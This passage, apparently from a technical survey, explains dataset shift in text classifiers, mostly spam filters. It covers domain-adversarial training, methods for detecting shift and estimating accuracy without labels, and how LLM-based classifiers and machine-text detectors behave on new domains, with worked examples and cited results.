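Blitzer, Foster and Kakade tested this assumption using labels for every product type. A model trained on book and kitchen reviews together had a mean squared error of 1.38 stars squared on books, compared with 1.35 for a model trained on books alone. They report similar results for other pairs of products. These results are good evidence for the assumption in reviews, but they have little bearing on spam, where users may disagree about the same message.

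### Measuring the distance between domains

The divergence is hard to calculate exactly. Ben-David and colleagues approximated it by training a linear classifier to distinguish source reviews from target reviews, a method also used to estimate importance weights. If the samples are equally large and the classifier's error rate is e, the estimate of half the divergence is 1 − 2e. An error rate of 50%, which is no better than chance, gives zero, and one of 20% gives 0.6. The estimate tends to be too low because it is based on single classifiers rather than disagreements between pairs of them, and because training may not find the best classifier.

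They tested whether the estimate was useful on product reviews, with clothing as the target and other products as the sources. The more distant sources led to higher target errors, as the theory suggests. With only one target, this is modest evidence that the measure ranks sources correctly. There was far too little data for the limit itself to be meaningful, and for books and DVDs the estimated distance alone was above one half, which is the error rate of random guessing.

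Adaptation can succeed even when the divergence is large. Blitzer, Foster and Kakade showed that a classifier can in principle transfer perfectly between domains with very different vocabularies, as long as unlabelled text links every useful target word to words that also appear in the source.

The theory also covers multiple sources. A mixture of sources can resemble the target more closely than any one of them does. For example, 20% of messages on the company's new mail server go to type A accounts and 80% to type B. A mixture of the two types in the same proportions has zero divergence from the target, although each type alone is far from it.

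### Making the domains indistinguishable

If the divergence between domains limits the target error, an obvious idea is to choose features that make the divergence small. In *Candidate talk*, a lecture from the end of his doctorate, Blitzer had already concluded from the theory that a good representation should make the domains look similar but keep the information that separates the classes.

Ganin and colleagues turned this into a training method for neural networks in 2016, known as domain-adversarial training. The network has three parts. A feature extractor g turns each input into a list of numbers, a label classifier h predicts the class from those numbers, and a discriminator q predicts from the same numbers whether the input came from the source or the target. Training adjusts q to lower its own loss, and adjusts g and h to

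minimise [label loss of h(g(x)) on the source] − μ × [loss of q(g(x)) on both domains]

Because of the minus sign, the extractor is trained to make the discriminator fail, and the constant μ controls how strongly. Only the first part requires class labels, which come from the source. If the discriminator does no better than chance after training, the two domains have become hard to distinguish, and the engineer uses g and h on the target.

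*Adversarial Deep Averaging Networks* applies the same design to sentiment in different languages, with a discriminator that predicts the language of a text. Labelled texts in one language train the sentiment classifier, and unlabelled texts in both languages train the discriminator. Unlike structural correspondence learning, this design doesn't require anyone to choose pivots. *Adaptive Semi-supervised Learning for Cross-domain Sentiment Classification* (2018) criticises pivot methods for requiring that choice and for not directly minimising the distance between the two distributions.

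### When alignment causes errors

Alignment lowers the divergence and ordinary training lowers the source error, but neither ensures that λ is low. Because λ depends on the representation, alignment can raise it, as hiding the account type did.

Suppose 20% of source mail and 60% of target mail is spam, and the extractor aligns the two perfectly, so that g(x) has the same distribution in both. The classifier sees only g(x), so it must flag the same share of messages in both. Call this share f. In any population,

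f = share of spam − share missed + share wrongly flagged

The error rate is the sum of the last two shares, so it is at least as large as the gap between f and the share of spam:

source error ≥ |f − 0.2| and target error ≥ |f − 0.6|

Adding these shows that the two error rates sum to at least 0.4, whatever f is. If the filter makes no mistakes on the source, it flags 20% of the target mail and misclassifies at least 40% of all target mail. In the best case, it flags only spam but still misses two thirds of the spam.

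This can happen even if a perfect filter for both domains existed before the alignment. The engineer would see zero source error and zero divergence, but would not see that λ had risen to at least 40%. If alignment is imperfect and the flagged shares can differ by up to ten points, the minimum sum of the errors falls to 30 points. In 2019, Zhao and colleagues proved a more general limit, in which the unavoidable error grows with the difference in class proportions and shrinks if the representations stay different.

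If the difference in class proportions is known, importance weights for each class (here, 3 for spam and 0.5 for legitimate mail) can remove it, and alignment then no longer forces these errors. Without target labels, estimating the target's share of spam requires an assumption such as prior shift.

Equal proportions don't guarantee success either, because the extractor may match the wrong classes. Zhao and colleagues gave an example, recast here as spam filtering, in which each message is represented by a single number. Source messages are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −½ are spam. Target messages are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1½ are spam. A filter that marks everything between −½ and 1½ as spam is always right in both domains.

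If the extractor now adds 1 to every source message and subtracts 1 from every target message, both sets are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so they are perfectly aligned. But spam occupies the upper half of the range in the source and the lower half in the target. Any filter's error rates on the source and target therefore sum to 100%, so a filter that is always right on the source is always wrong on the target.

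The training objective does not rule out such a match, but real networks may often avoid it because similar words tend to get similar representations, so "excellent" is represented the same way whichever domain it comes from. Tests on balanced data can also hide the problem with class proportions. The labelled reviews in the 2007 collection are half favorable and half unfavorable for every product type, which is unlikely to be true of the reviews a shop receives.

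Another way to use unlabelled target text is self-training, in which the classifier labels the target examples it is most confident about and then trains on them as if the labels were correct. It can learn new vocabulary this way. For example, if it labels a review containing both "excellent" and "a breeze" as positive because of the first word, it can learn to associate the second phrase with positive reviews. If the confident labels are wrong, as they would be for the user who disagrees about the newsletter, retraining reinforces the mistake.

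### Mixing source labels with a few target labels

Once the engineer has some labelled target examples, the simplest approach is to train on both sets and decide how much each should count. Ben-David and colleagues studied classifiers that minimise

α × (error on target examples) + (1 − α) × (error on source examples)

With α = 1 the classifier ignores the source, and with α = 0 it ignores the target. The best value depends on two kinds of error. A classifier trained only on m target examples suffers from sampling noise of roughly √(d/m), where d here measures the classifier's flexibility and, for a linear classifier, is the number of features plus one. Source examples reduce the noise but add a mismatch, A, made up of half the divergence and λ. More source data can't reduce the mismatch. The source stops being useful once the noise from using the target alone is as small as the mismatch,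 which happens when

m = d / A²

For the clothing reviews, the researchers used 1,600 features and an estimated mismatch of 0.715, which gives 1,601 / 0.715², or about 3,130 labelled reviews. With more labelled clothing reviews than this, adding even an unlimited number of source reviews would do more harm than good.

Below that threshold, the formula gives target examples extra weight. With 1,600 source reviews and 100 target reviews, the target reviews' share of the total weight, α, is about 0.10, so each target review counts 1.8 times as much as a source review. With 1,000 target reviews, α is about 0.63 and each counts 2.7 times as much. In the paper's experiments, the values of α derived from the theory also gave low error on real reviews.

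The figure of 3,130 is only a rough guide, since it comes from an upper limit on the error with some constants left out, but the formula does show why a compact representation helps when labels are scarce. If a method summarised each review in 100 numbers, as Blitzer, Foster and Kakade's did, and the mismatch stayed the same, the threshold would drop to about 200 target labels.

### Copying the features

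A single weighted mixture assumes that one set of feature weights can serve both domains. In 2007, Daumé proposed a simple way to drop this assumption. Make three copies of every feature: one shared, one for the source and one for the target. If x is the original list of features and 0 is a list of zeros of the same length, the new lists are

source example: (x, x, 0)

target example: (x, 0, x)

Any ordinary training method can then learn three sets of weights: w₀ for the shared copy of the features, w_S for the source copy and w_T for the target copy. A feature's total weight is w₀ + w_S in the source and w₀ + w_T in the target. Training usually penalises large weights, so it tends to put what the domains have in common into w₀, which incurs a smaller penalty than learning it twice.

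"Prescription" had a likelihood ratio of 100 in the office worker's mail and 0.8 in the pharmacist's. The right weights, in log odds, are about 4.6 and −0.2. Suppose the office worker's mail is the source, and training finds the weights with the smallest sum of squares among those that fit the data exactly.

| Labelled mail from the pharmacist | w₀ | w_S | w_T | Weight for the office worker | Weight for the pharmacist |
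|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None with the word | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| Plenty with the word | 1.5 | 3.1 | −1.7 | 4.6 | −0.2 |

Without target labels for the word, the pharmacist's filter gives it half the source weight, which is cautious but still wrong for her. With enough labels, her own copy corrects the weight without changing the office worker's filter. A few labels would give a result in between.

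Ben-David and colleagues describe Daumé's method as empirically successful, and note that methods of this type can help even when the best classifiers for the two domains are quite different. In that case, λ is large and adaptation without labels fails. However, these methods require labelled data from every domain and don't use unlabelled data, so they can't give a weight to "a breeze" until someone labels a review that contains it.

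### Continued pretraining and light fine-tuning

Engineers who start from a pretrained language model can also use unlabelled target text to continue its pretraining. The model has already learned to predict missing or following words in a huge general collection of text. In continued pretraining, it learns to do the same on text from the target domain, before the engineer trains it on labelled examples. This resembles structural correspondence learning, except that the model learns to predict almost any word from its context rather than only the pivots on a chosen list, so nobody has to decide which words keep their meaning across domains.

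In 2020, Gururangan and colleagues continued pretraining the language model RoBERTa on unlabelled text from biomedical papers, computer science papers, news and reviews. This improved results on most of the eight classification tasks they drew from the same domains. Text from an unrelated domain generally did not help, so the benefit did not come merely from more training. The tests used labelled training examples from the target task, so they show that unlabelled text makes those labels more useful, but are weaker evidence that it can replace them. For example, even a large set of unlabelled messages doesn't show which newsletters a particular user wants.

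Light fine-tuning adjusts only a small part of the model to the target labels, which leaves less room for memorising them. An engineer might retrain only the last layer, as Kirichenko and colleagues did to remove shortcuts. Another common choice is low-rank adaptation, which leaves each large table of weights W unchanged and adds the product of two thin tables to it:

new weights = W + BA

If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, B might have 1,000 rows and 8 columns, and A might have 8 rows and 1,000 columns. Training then fits 16,000 numbers instead of a million. The smallest adjustment changes only the constant added to the spam score. This is enough under prior shift, but it can't change how the filter treats "prescription".

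### Whether to label a small sample

A classifier should learn more about rare words from unlabelled text than from a small labelled sample. Suppose "a breeze" occurs in 2% of kitchen reviews. It would appear about twice in a sample of 100 labelled reviews, with a 13% chance of not appearing at all. In 5,000 unlabelled reviews it would appear about 100 times, often enough to learn which pivots accompany it. But for a common word whose meaning has changed, a few dozen labels are more useful than any amount of unlabelled text.

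The experiments are consistent with using both the learned links and target labels. When Blitzer, Foster and Kakade added up to 500 labelled target reviews, their adapted model still did better than a model without the links. They found the same when they adapted a model that labels each word as a noun, verb or other part of speech from newspaper articles to biomedical abstracts. In that task, the adapted model trained on both domains also beat one trained only on all the available target labels.

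These results come from models built on word counts. Current language models have already learned in pretraining that "a breeze" is usually praise, which probably makes pivot links less useful and a small labelled sample more useful. The sample still has to cover whatever is peculiar to the target domain.

Labelling a random sample of 100 target messages seems worthwhile even when adaptation without labels appears to work. A sample used only for testing estimates the filter's error on target mail with a standard error of at most five percentage points. The aligned filter that made no mistakes on source mail would get about 40 of the 100 wrong.

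## How can one tell that a shift has happened, and of which kind?

Labelling a random sample of target messages is the most direct way to check a filter, but a company may not want to pay for that every week. With unlabelled mail, which is free, it can detect that the mail has changed and sometimes estimate roughly how much accuracy the filter has lost, but it usually needs labels to find the cause.

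### Noticing a change

A two-sample test measures how surprising the difference between two collections would be if both came from the same population. Suppose a filter flagged 206 of 1,000 messages last month and 156 of 1,000 this month. The chi-squared test, which Fawcett used to find bursts of words, gives a statistic of 8.4. If only chance were at work, the statistic would exceed 6.63 about 1% of the time. With a tenth as many messages and the same flag rates, it would be 0.84, which chance could easily produce.

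For a continuous quantity such as a spam score, a common choice is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

Z = maximum over z of |share of old scores below z − share of new scores below z|

Running such a test on each of 20,000 words at a 5% significance level would produce about 1,000 false alarms even if no word's frequency had changed. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.00025% here, so the tests detect only large changes in a word's frequency.

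It therefore helps to compress each input into a few numbers first. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton compared ways of doing this on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 images in *Failing Loudly* (2018). One way is to run the existing classifier on old and new inputs and compare the probabilities it gives to each class. Black-box shift estimation uses the same kind of output to estimate class proportions. Another way is to train a second classifier on half the data to tell old inputs from new ones, then check whether it beats guessing on the other half. With 1,000 held-out inputs, half of them new, an accuracy above about 53% is unlikely to be luck.

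The researchers created shifts by adding noise, rotating and moving the images, or removing examples of one class. The table gives the share of tests that detected the shift at the 5% level, for each number of new images available.

| What the test compared | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| The classifier's probabilities | 47% | 70% | 79% |
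| The classifier's predicted classes | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Old-versus-new classifier's accuracy | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The existing classifier's probabilities worked best, which is convenient because an engineer already has them. The classifier trained to tell old images from new ones did badly with few images, probably in part because it needs half of them for training.

These averages combine very different shifts. When the new data contained only one class and some of the images were altered, 20 images were enough to detect the change every time. Removing some or all of one class, which is a prior shift, was much harder to detect. The best method detected it 7% of the time with 200 images and 70% with 10,000. All of these shifts were artificial, and Rabanser and colleagues left text to future work.

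### Harmless changes and invisible harm

With enough data, a test will detect differences that don't matter. Rabanser and colleagues found a shift between the original training and test sets of MNIST, which supposedly come from a random split. The handwritten sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right, a difference with a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ and no apparent effect on accuracy. In another experiment, the old photographs showed objects from one half of the viewing angles and the new ones from the other half. The test detected the change, but the classifier was just as accurate.

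A classifier that sees whole email messages can tell old from new by the dates in the headers, so harmless alarms are almost certain. In his lecture slides *Dataset Shifts in Autonomous Systems*, Weimer (2019) warns against including data just because they are available, since this leads to many false alarms. He also describes a two-stage approach, in which a simple test runs continuously and an alarm triggers a second test that makes fewer assumptions about the data.

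To separate harmful shifts from harmless ones, Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the inputs that the old-versus-new classifier is most confident are new, then checking the original classifier's accuracy on them. In their experiments, this meant labelling 0.1% to 1% of the examples. If an inbox started to receive German mail, the method would find it quickly. But it selects the most unusual messages, and the filter could be much less accurate on those than on new mail as a whole.

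The method would also miss a change in the correct label for familiar mail. Weimer notes that when p(y|x) changes and p(x) stays the same, nobody can detect the shift without labels. For example, a user who tires of a newsletter may want it labeled differently, even though the incoming mail is the same as before.

Changes can also cancel out. The earlier filter, which catches 95% of spam and wrongly flags 2% of legitimate mail, flags 20.6% of an inbox that is 20% spam. If spam rises to 30% of mail and the share the filter catches falls to 64%, it still flags 20.6% of the inbox, but its error rate rises from 2.6% to 12.2%.

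### One flag rate, two explanations

Even an obvious change may be ambiguous. If the same filter's flag rate drops from 20.6% to 15.6%, there could be less spam, or the spam could have become harder to catch.

| | Spam share | Spam caught | All mail flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20% | 95% | 20.6% | 97.4% |
| Less spam | 14.6% | 95% | 15.6% | 97.6% |
| Harder spam | 20% | 70% | 15.6% | 92.4% |

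Lowering every message's spam probability is right in the first case. In the second it is harmful, as with the rewritten spam described earlier, and the filter needs new training examples instead.

The full distribution of scores sometimes helps distinguish prior shift from other kinds. Under prior shift, the new scores must be a mixture of the old spam scores and the old legitimate scores. If many messages now score in the middle of the range, where few messages of either class used to be, a change in the proportions of spam and legitimate mail can't be the whole explanation.

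But a good match doesn't prove prior shift. Suppose 27% of the spam now gets the same scores as legitimate mail, while the rest scores as before. The scores then have the same distribution as if spam had fallen to 14.6% of mail. This is a realistic case, because spammers try to make their messages look legitimate.

Labeling a small sample of messages is enough to tell the two cases apart. Someone who reads 200 randomly chosen messages that the filter delivered should find about two spam messages if there is simply less spam, and about 14 if the spam has become harder to catch.

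### What a labelled sample costs

For a random sample of n messages and an accuracy of a, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(a(1 − a) / n)

With 400 labels and an accuracy near 90%, this is 2.9 percentage points either way. Halving it takes four times as many labels.

The same 400 labels give a much less precise estimate for spam alone. If 20% of the mail is spam, the sample contains about 80 spam messages, and a catch rate near 70% has a margin of error of ten points. If 1% is spam, the sample contains about four spam messages. An engineer can get a more precise estimate from the same number of labels by sampling flagged and delivered messages separately, then weighting each group by its share of the mail.

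Overall accuracy can also be misleading when accuracy varies by topic. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) reports that one fake news detector had an average accuracy of 88.65% on Chinese social media posts, but ranged from 97.37% on military topics to 75.00% on science. Two other detectors had nearly the same overall accuracy, 91.58% and 91.63%, but their accuracy on their worst topics was 86.96% and 89.66%, respectively. Measuring accuracy on each of the nine topics as precisely as overall accuracy would take roughly nine times as many labels.

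### Estimating accuracy from confidence

In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proposed average thresholded confidence, a way to estimate accuracy without target labels. The engineer chooses a confidence threshold so that the share of held-back source messages below it equals the classifier's error rate on those messages. Suppose a filter misclassifies 5% of the held-back messages. If 5% of all the held-back messages have a confidence below 0.8, the threshold is 0.8. If 12% of target messages then fall below 0.8, the estimated error rate on the target is 12%.

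They also proved that no such method can work for every shift. Suppose half of the source mail is spam, a word occurs in 40% of spam and 10% of legitimate mail, and a filter flags every message containing the word. The filter correctly classifies 80% of messages with the word and 60% of those without it. Grouped by class, it correctly classifies 40% of spam and 90% of legitimate mail. In the target, the word's frequency falls from 25% of messages to 16%.

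Under covariate shift, accuracy on mail with the word and on mail without it stays the same, so the new overall accuracy is 0.16 × 80% + 0.84 × 60% ≈ 63%. Under prior shift, accuracy on spam and on legitimate mail stays the same, and a word frequency of 16% implies that 20% of mail is spam. The overall accuracy is then 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 90% = 80%, even though the unlabelled mail is the same in both cases.

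The threshold method nevertheless did well in experiments. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. "Average confidence" estimates accuracy as the classifier's mean confidence on the target. "Disagreement" estimates the error rate from how often two separately trained copies of a classifier disagree.

| Data | Threshold | Average confidence | Disagreement |
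|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 1.6 | 2.4 | 17.9 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 7.1 | 11.0 | 16.7 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 0.8 | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| Living-17 (images), new subtypes of each class | 11.4 | 26.1 | 23.5 |

An error of 1.6 points is smaller than the margin of error from 400 labels, but an error of 7.1 points is more than twice that margin. Without labels, an engineer can't tell which to expect.

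Shortcuts are likely to make accuracy harder to predict. Garg and colleagues proved that their method works in a simple model where a shortcut becomes less reliable, provided that the other feature separates the classes perfectly and keeps the same distribution within each class. But *ODP-Bench* (2025), a newer comparison, reports that current methods of predicting accuracy failed on data sets whose subpopulations had a strong spurious correlation with the label. They did not fail when the researchers split images by category, without such a correlation.

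A filter's confidence can stay the same even when its accuracy collapses, as it could at the company that opened an office abroad. A filter that used only the time zone was right 80% of the time in the old offices and 20% of the time in the new one. If half the mail is spam in every office, half the messages in every office also have a foreign time zone. The filter is 80% confident about every message in both the old offices and the new one.

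### Accuracy on the line

Another approach uses results from many models. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained thousands of image classifiers and compared each one's accuracy on familiar and shifted data. After they transformed both accuracies with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, the models lay close to a straight line for many shifts. The line accounted for 99.7% of the variation (R² = 0.997) for models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a newly collected version, and 98.4% for satellite photographs from later years.

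The line usually lay below the line of equal accuracy, so accuracy fell, but by a predictable amount. With a slope of 0.7 and an intercept of zero, for example, 90% on familiar data corresponds to 82% on shifted data, and 99% corresponds to 95%. An engineer who had labelled target results for a few models could fit the line and use it to predict the accuracy of others. The Ben-David bound gives only an upper limit on the target error.

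Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why this happens. Let the two classes have centers at μ and −μ, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ then has accuracy Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)). In the target, the center moves to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and the noise becomes γσ. Substituting these gives

Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = (α / γ) × Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + (β / γσ) × (θ·Δ / ‖θ‖)

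With many features, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed θ, so the last term is close to zero and every classifier falls near the same line. The argument fails if Δ depends on the classifier. A spammer who knows the filter's weights will choose a direction that lowers its accuracy, and Miller and colleagues note that the relationship can break down in that case.

Some evidence comes from programs that answer questions about a passage, which Miller (2022) tested in *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*. The usual test uses Wikipedia, and he collected new questions about other kinds of text. Performance dropped substantially on the new questions, but it had a very precise linear relationship with performance on the usual test, so the ranking of the programs often stayed the same. When the ranking holds, a company could reasonably choose the filter with the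 best source accuracy, even without knowing its target accuracy.

### Where the line breaks down

The 2021 study already contained exceptions. Models that detected tumors in tissue images with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, to 95% at a new hospital. Adding random noise to the CIFAR-10 images gave an R² of only 0.44, although noise with the same pattern of correlations as the images gave 0.93.

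Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) examined whether the usual tests include harmful shortcuts at all. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, they derived conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on a shortcut. Under these conditions, the positive relationship between models' accuracy on the original data and their accuracy on the shifted data disappears. They found that most leading benchmarks still show this relationship, and concluded that those benchmarks are poor tests of robustness to shortcuts.

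A harmful shift can also affect only part of a test set. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for groups of test examples on which models with higher source accuracy did worse. Their program gives each example a selection weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights to minimise

correlation(source accuracy, accuracy on selected examples) + λ × (S − sum of weights)²

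where S is the desired size of the group. On CivilComments, they used 710 language models and found such a group containing about half of the 52,823 test comments. Its correlation was about −0.3, which is modest. On chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 for the whole test set but −0.60 for a group containing 77% of it.

A program that searches for a negative correlation is likely to find one somewhere, so these figures need some caution. However, the researchers tested each group on models that weren't used to select it. They also found that random groups kept the strong positive correlation, while groups of the most misclassified examples had only a weak one, so the results don't simply reflect difficult or mislabelled examples. On one set of images, the largest group with a negative correlation was only 6% of the data. The published abstract says only that the positive correlation "can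 be" an artifact of combining different examples, whereas the preprint says it often is.

If a company's target mail resembles one of these groups, the filter with the best source accuracy may be one of the worst it could choose.

In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that wrong labels in the training data, combined with irrelevant features, can also be enough to make the correlation negative. A model can fit the wrong labels by giving weight to features that have nothing to do with the class, and those weights may cause errors when the features shift.

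Success on one new population may not predict success on another. Language models that do well on familiar data tend to do well elsewhere, so their scores on any two new populations will correlate for that reason alone. To remove this effect, *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) proposes measuring a model at several points during fine-tuning, subtracting from each new-population score the part predicted by the score on familiar data, and correlating the remainders between populations.

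### Dividing up a loss

Once labels show that accuracy has fallen, the engineer needs to know whether the inputs changed or the right answers did. The invented mailbox below contains both kinds of change.

| Type of mail | Share before | Share now | Error before | Error now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 60% | 2% | 2% |
| Newsletters | 10% | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| German | 0% | 10% | unknown | 30% |

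The overall error rate has risen from 2.8% to 10.2%. The obvious calculation would apply the old error rates to the new mix of mail, but there is no old error rate for German. In 2023, Cai and colleagues proposed going through a shared population, made up of inputs that are reasonably common both before and after the shift. Its distribution is proportional to

pₛ(x) pₜ(x) / [pₛ(x) + pₜ(x)]

In this mailbox, the shared population is 83% ordinary mail and 17% newsletters. The loss then divides into three parts:

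1. Moving from the old mix to the shared mix, with the old error rates, raises the error from 2.8% to 3.4%. These 0.6 points come from familiar but harder mail becoming more common.
2. Switching to the new error rates, with the shared mix, raises it to 5.1%. These 1.7 points come from a change in p(y|x).
3. Moving from the shared mix to the new mix raises it to 10.2%. These 5.1 points come from mail that used to be rare or absent.

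For real messages, a classifier trained to tell old messages from new ones, using equal numbers of each, can supply the weights. Each old message is weighted by its probability of being new, and each new message by its probability of being old. The method needs labels for both sets. Here, the largest part of the loss is a reason to collect and label more German mail and newsletters. Importance weights might help with the first part of the loss, but they can't correct the second.

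Changes in p(y|x) seem to be common in practice. Also in 2023, Jiashuo Liu and colleagues studied natural shifts in five collections of tabular data and found that this type was the most common. The result may not carry over to text, because a whole email omits less of what affects the outcome than a table with a few columns does. An omitted feature can turn a change in the mix of inputs into a change in p(y|x), as it did for the filter that saw only the greeting.

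Part of an apparent loss in performance may come from how people labelled the data. In *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on tumors of six types, then tested it on two groups of patients whose doctors had used a standard with only five, so every prediction of the sixth type counted as an error. The researchers first prevented the classifier from choosing that type, then used EM to correct for changed class proportions.

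| Accuracy | First group (987 patients) | Second group (266 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 73.76% | 63.16% |
| Sixth type removed | 79.74% | 68.42% |
| Class proportions also corrected | 80.65% | 74.06% |

The first step, which they call the dominant correction, helped more in the first group, but correcting the proportions helped slightly more in the second. Correcting the proportions also lowered macro-averaged F1, a measure that gives every type equal weight.

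The researchers also tested whether predictions alone, without true labels, could reveal that the sixth type was missing. When they did not specify in advance that it was missing, EM still estimated that 7.5% of patients had it, and two other detection methods also failed. The researchers concluded that the list of possible labels has to come from the data's documentation. A company comparing two offices' spam filters would likewise need to check whether both offices count unwanted newsletters as spam.

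## Do classifiers built on large language models still fail under shift?

An engineer can turn a large language model into a classifier by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on labelled examples of the task. The engineer can also ask it a question, such as "Is this email spam or legitimate?", and use the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. Researchers usually call this second method "zero-shot" classification because it needs no labelled examples of the task.

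Like any other trained classifier, a fine-tuned classifier can learn shortcut features and class proportions from its labelled examples. An instructed classifier has no labelled examples to learn these from, but what it labels as spam depends on the instruction and its general training, and may differ from what the user considers spam.

### What counts as out-of-distribution

For a fine-tuned classifier, "out-of-distribution" usually means unlike the labelled examples, but the model has already trained on a huge amount of other text. In *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?*, Meher (2026) notes that ModernBERT, a general-purpose model from 2024, trained on about 600 times as much text as the original BERT, and argues that this text must have included plenty of news and analysis about armed conflict. Conflict reports are therefore not new to ModernBERT the way German mail was new to a filter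 trained only on English.

Specialised training can still help even when a model has had some exposure to a subject. After fine-tuning on terrorist attacks from before 2017, ModernBERT identified the type of later attacks with 75.5% accuracy, compared with 79.3% for ConfliBERT, a model pretrained on texts about conflict. Most of the gap came from rare types of attack.

An instructed classifier has no labelled source to compare the target with, and the developers of commercial models often keep their training data secret. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) found that 614 of the 1,076 test messages in one data set also appear in another public collection, so the models they tested might have trained on them. They also compared two releases of a model called Nimble on questions from a public data set. The earlier release scored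 87.2%, and the later one, whose training data included public questions from the same source, scored 96.3%.

### Detectors of machine-written text

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, fine-tuned RoBERTa to tell machine-written text from human writing. When the training and test texts came from the same benchmark, this simple detector roughly matched or beat the specialised detectors it was compared with. It often did much worse on other benchmarks. The table gives results for a detector trained on MAGE, a collection that covers ten kinds of text and 27 language models.

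| Test data | AUC | Machine text caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 0.982 | 80.1% |
| IntelLabs (peer reviews) | 0.931 | 52.9% |
| MIRAGE (five kinds of text) | 0.787 | 24.2% |
| FAID (academic writing) | 0.718 | 3.8% |

A new benchmark isn't always harder for a detector. The MAGE detector caught 89.6% of the machine-written text in HC3, a collection of answers by people and by an early version of ChatGPT.

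AUC can make a detector look much better than it would be in use. A detector trained on MIRAGE had an AUC of 0.920 on FAID but caught only 4.2% of the machine text. For example, suppose 8% of human texts score above every machine text and the other 92% score below all of them. The AUC is then 0.92, but any threshold that catches even one machine text also flags at least 8% of the human texts.

On FAID's own test sets, accuracy fell much more when the kind of writing changed than when the language model did. The sets have three classes, for texts written by a person, by a model, or by both together. A detector trained on FAID's theses and abstracts was 93.7% accurate on similar texts and 92.7% accurate when unfamiliar language models had written the machine text. Its accuracy fell to 72.7% on essays from an English language exam, even though the language models were familiar.

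Training on several benchmarks together didn't solve the problem. When Shen and colleagues held out MAGE and trained on the other benchmarks, the best AUC on MAGE was 0.61. On FAID, the best mixture of sources reached 0.828, which was worse than training on MIRAGE alone.

### Confident false alarms

To isolate the effect of subject matter, the researchers also trained detectors on nine of MAGE's ten domains and tested them on the tenth, leaving out each domain in turn. At a 1% false-positive rate, the detectors caught between 27.4% and 86.6% of the machine text, with an average of 58.8%.

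The detector was badly overconfident. In tests on 10,000 texts, half of them human-written, it gave 99.4% of the texts either at least a 95% or at most a 5% probability of being machine-written, but it was right about only 69% of these. Nearly all of these confident mistakes were human texts, 60.4% of which received a probability of at least 95%.

Even if the detectors gave every machine-written text a score of at least 95% likely to be machine-written, such a score would be only 1.7 times as likely for a machine-written text as for a human-written one (100 / 60.4). When half the texts are machine-written, on average at most 62% of the texts with that score are machine-written. The detectors' confidence would not have revealed the problem, since it averaged at least 94%.

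Shen and colleagues do not establish why so many of the mistakes were on human writing. The detectors may have learned to recognise people's writing from nine particular sources and treated anything else as machine-written. If so, there is more reason to doubt false-positive rates measured on older emails, such as those in the study of machine-written spam.

### What a few target labels repaired

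The researchers trained a low-rank adapter, with about 0.7% as many parameters as the full model, to adjust to any of the nine familiar domains after a few training steps on ten human and ten machine texts. They then gave each detector the same number of texts from its new domain, and the average share of machine text caught rose from 58.8% to 62.5%.

Combining the original and adapted detectors raised it to 69.0%. The combination weights the original detector by its own confidence:

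combined probability = w × original probability + (1 − w) × adapted probability

w = 2 × |original probability − 0.5|

This raised AUC above the original detector's in all ten domains, but in one of them the share caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 66.2% to 63.6%. Shen and colleagues describe the result as an improvement in all ten.

The formula can't correct the original detector's confident false alarms, which all keep a score above 85%. If the original detector gives a human text a machine probability of 95%, then w is 0.9 and the combined probability is at least 0.9 × 95% = 85.5%, even if the adapted detector gives the text 0%. The combination improves the ranking of the texts, so it can help if the engineer also raises the threshold. But setting a threshold that only 1% of human texts exceed takes hundreds of human texts from the new domain, and the adaptation used ten.

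The particular examples may not have contributed much either. On HC3, varying the number of examples per class from 5 to 50 made little difference, and the adapted detector, used alone, caught less machine text than the original (86.0% compared with 89.6%). Ordinary fine-tuning on a separate set of labelled target examples worked better for the exam essays, raising accuracy from 72.7% to 91.5%. Most of the cross-domain results come from a single training run, so small differences between the methods are uncertain.

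### An instructed classifier has no training prior

Iqbal and colleagues studied a narrower change, in which only the class proportions differ. Their preprint is about Jev, a commercial instructed classifier released in September 2026. Jev takes a text and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option. They compared Jev with DeBERTa, a language model similar to RoBERTa, which they fine-tuned on each task's full training set. Two of the five tasks were sorting requests to digital assistants by intent. The other three were classifying financial sentiment, hate speech and types of question.

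They simulated prior shift by drawing new class proportions at random and resampling the test examples to match. The measure was expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

calibration error = Σ (group's share of predictions) × |accuracy − average confidence|

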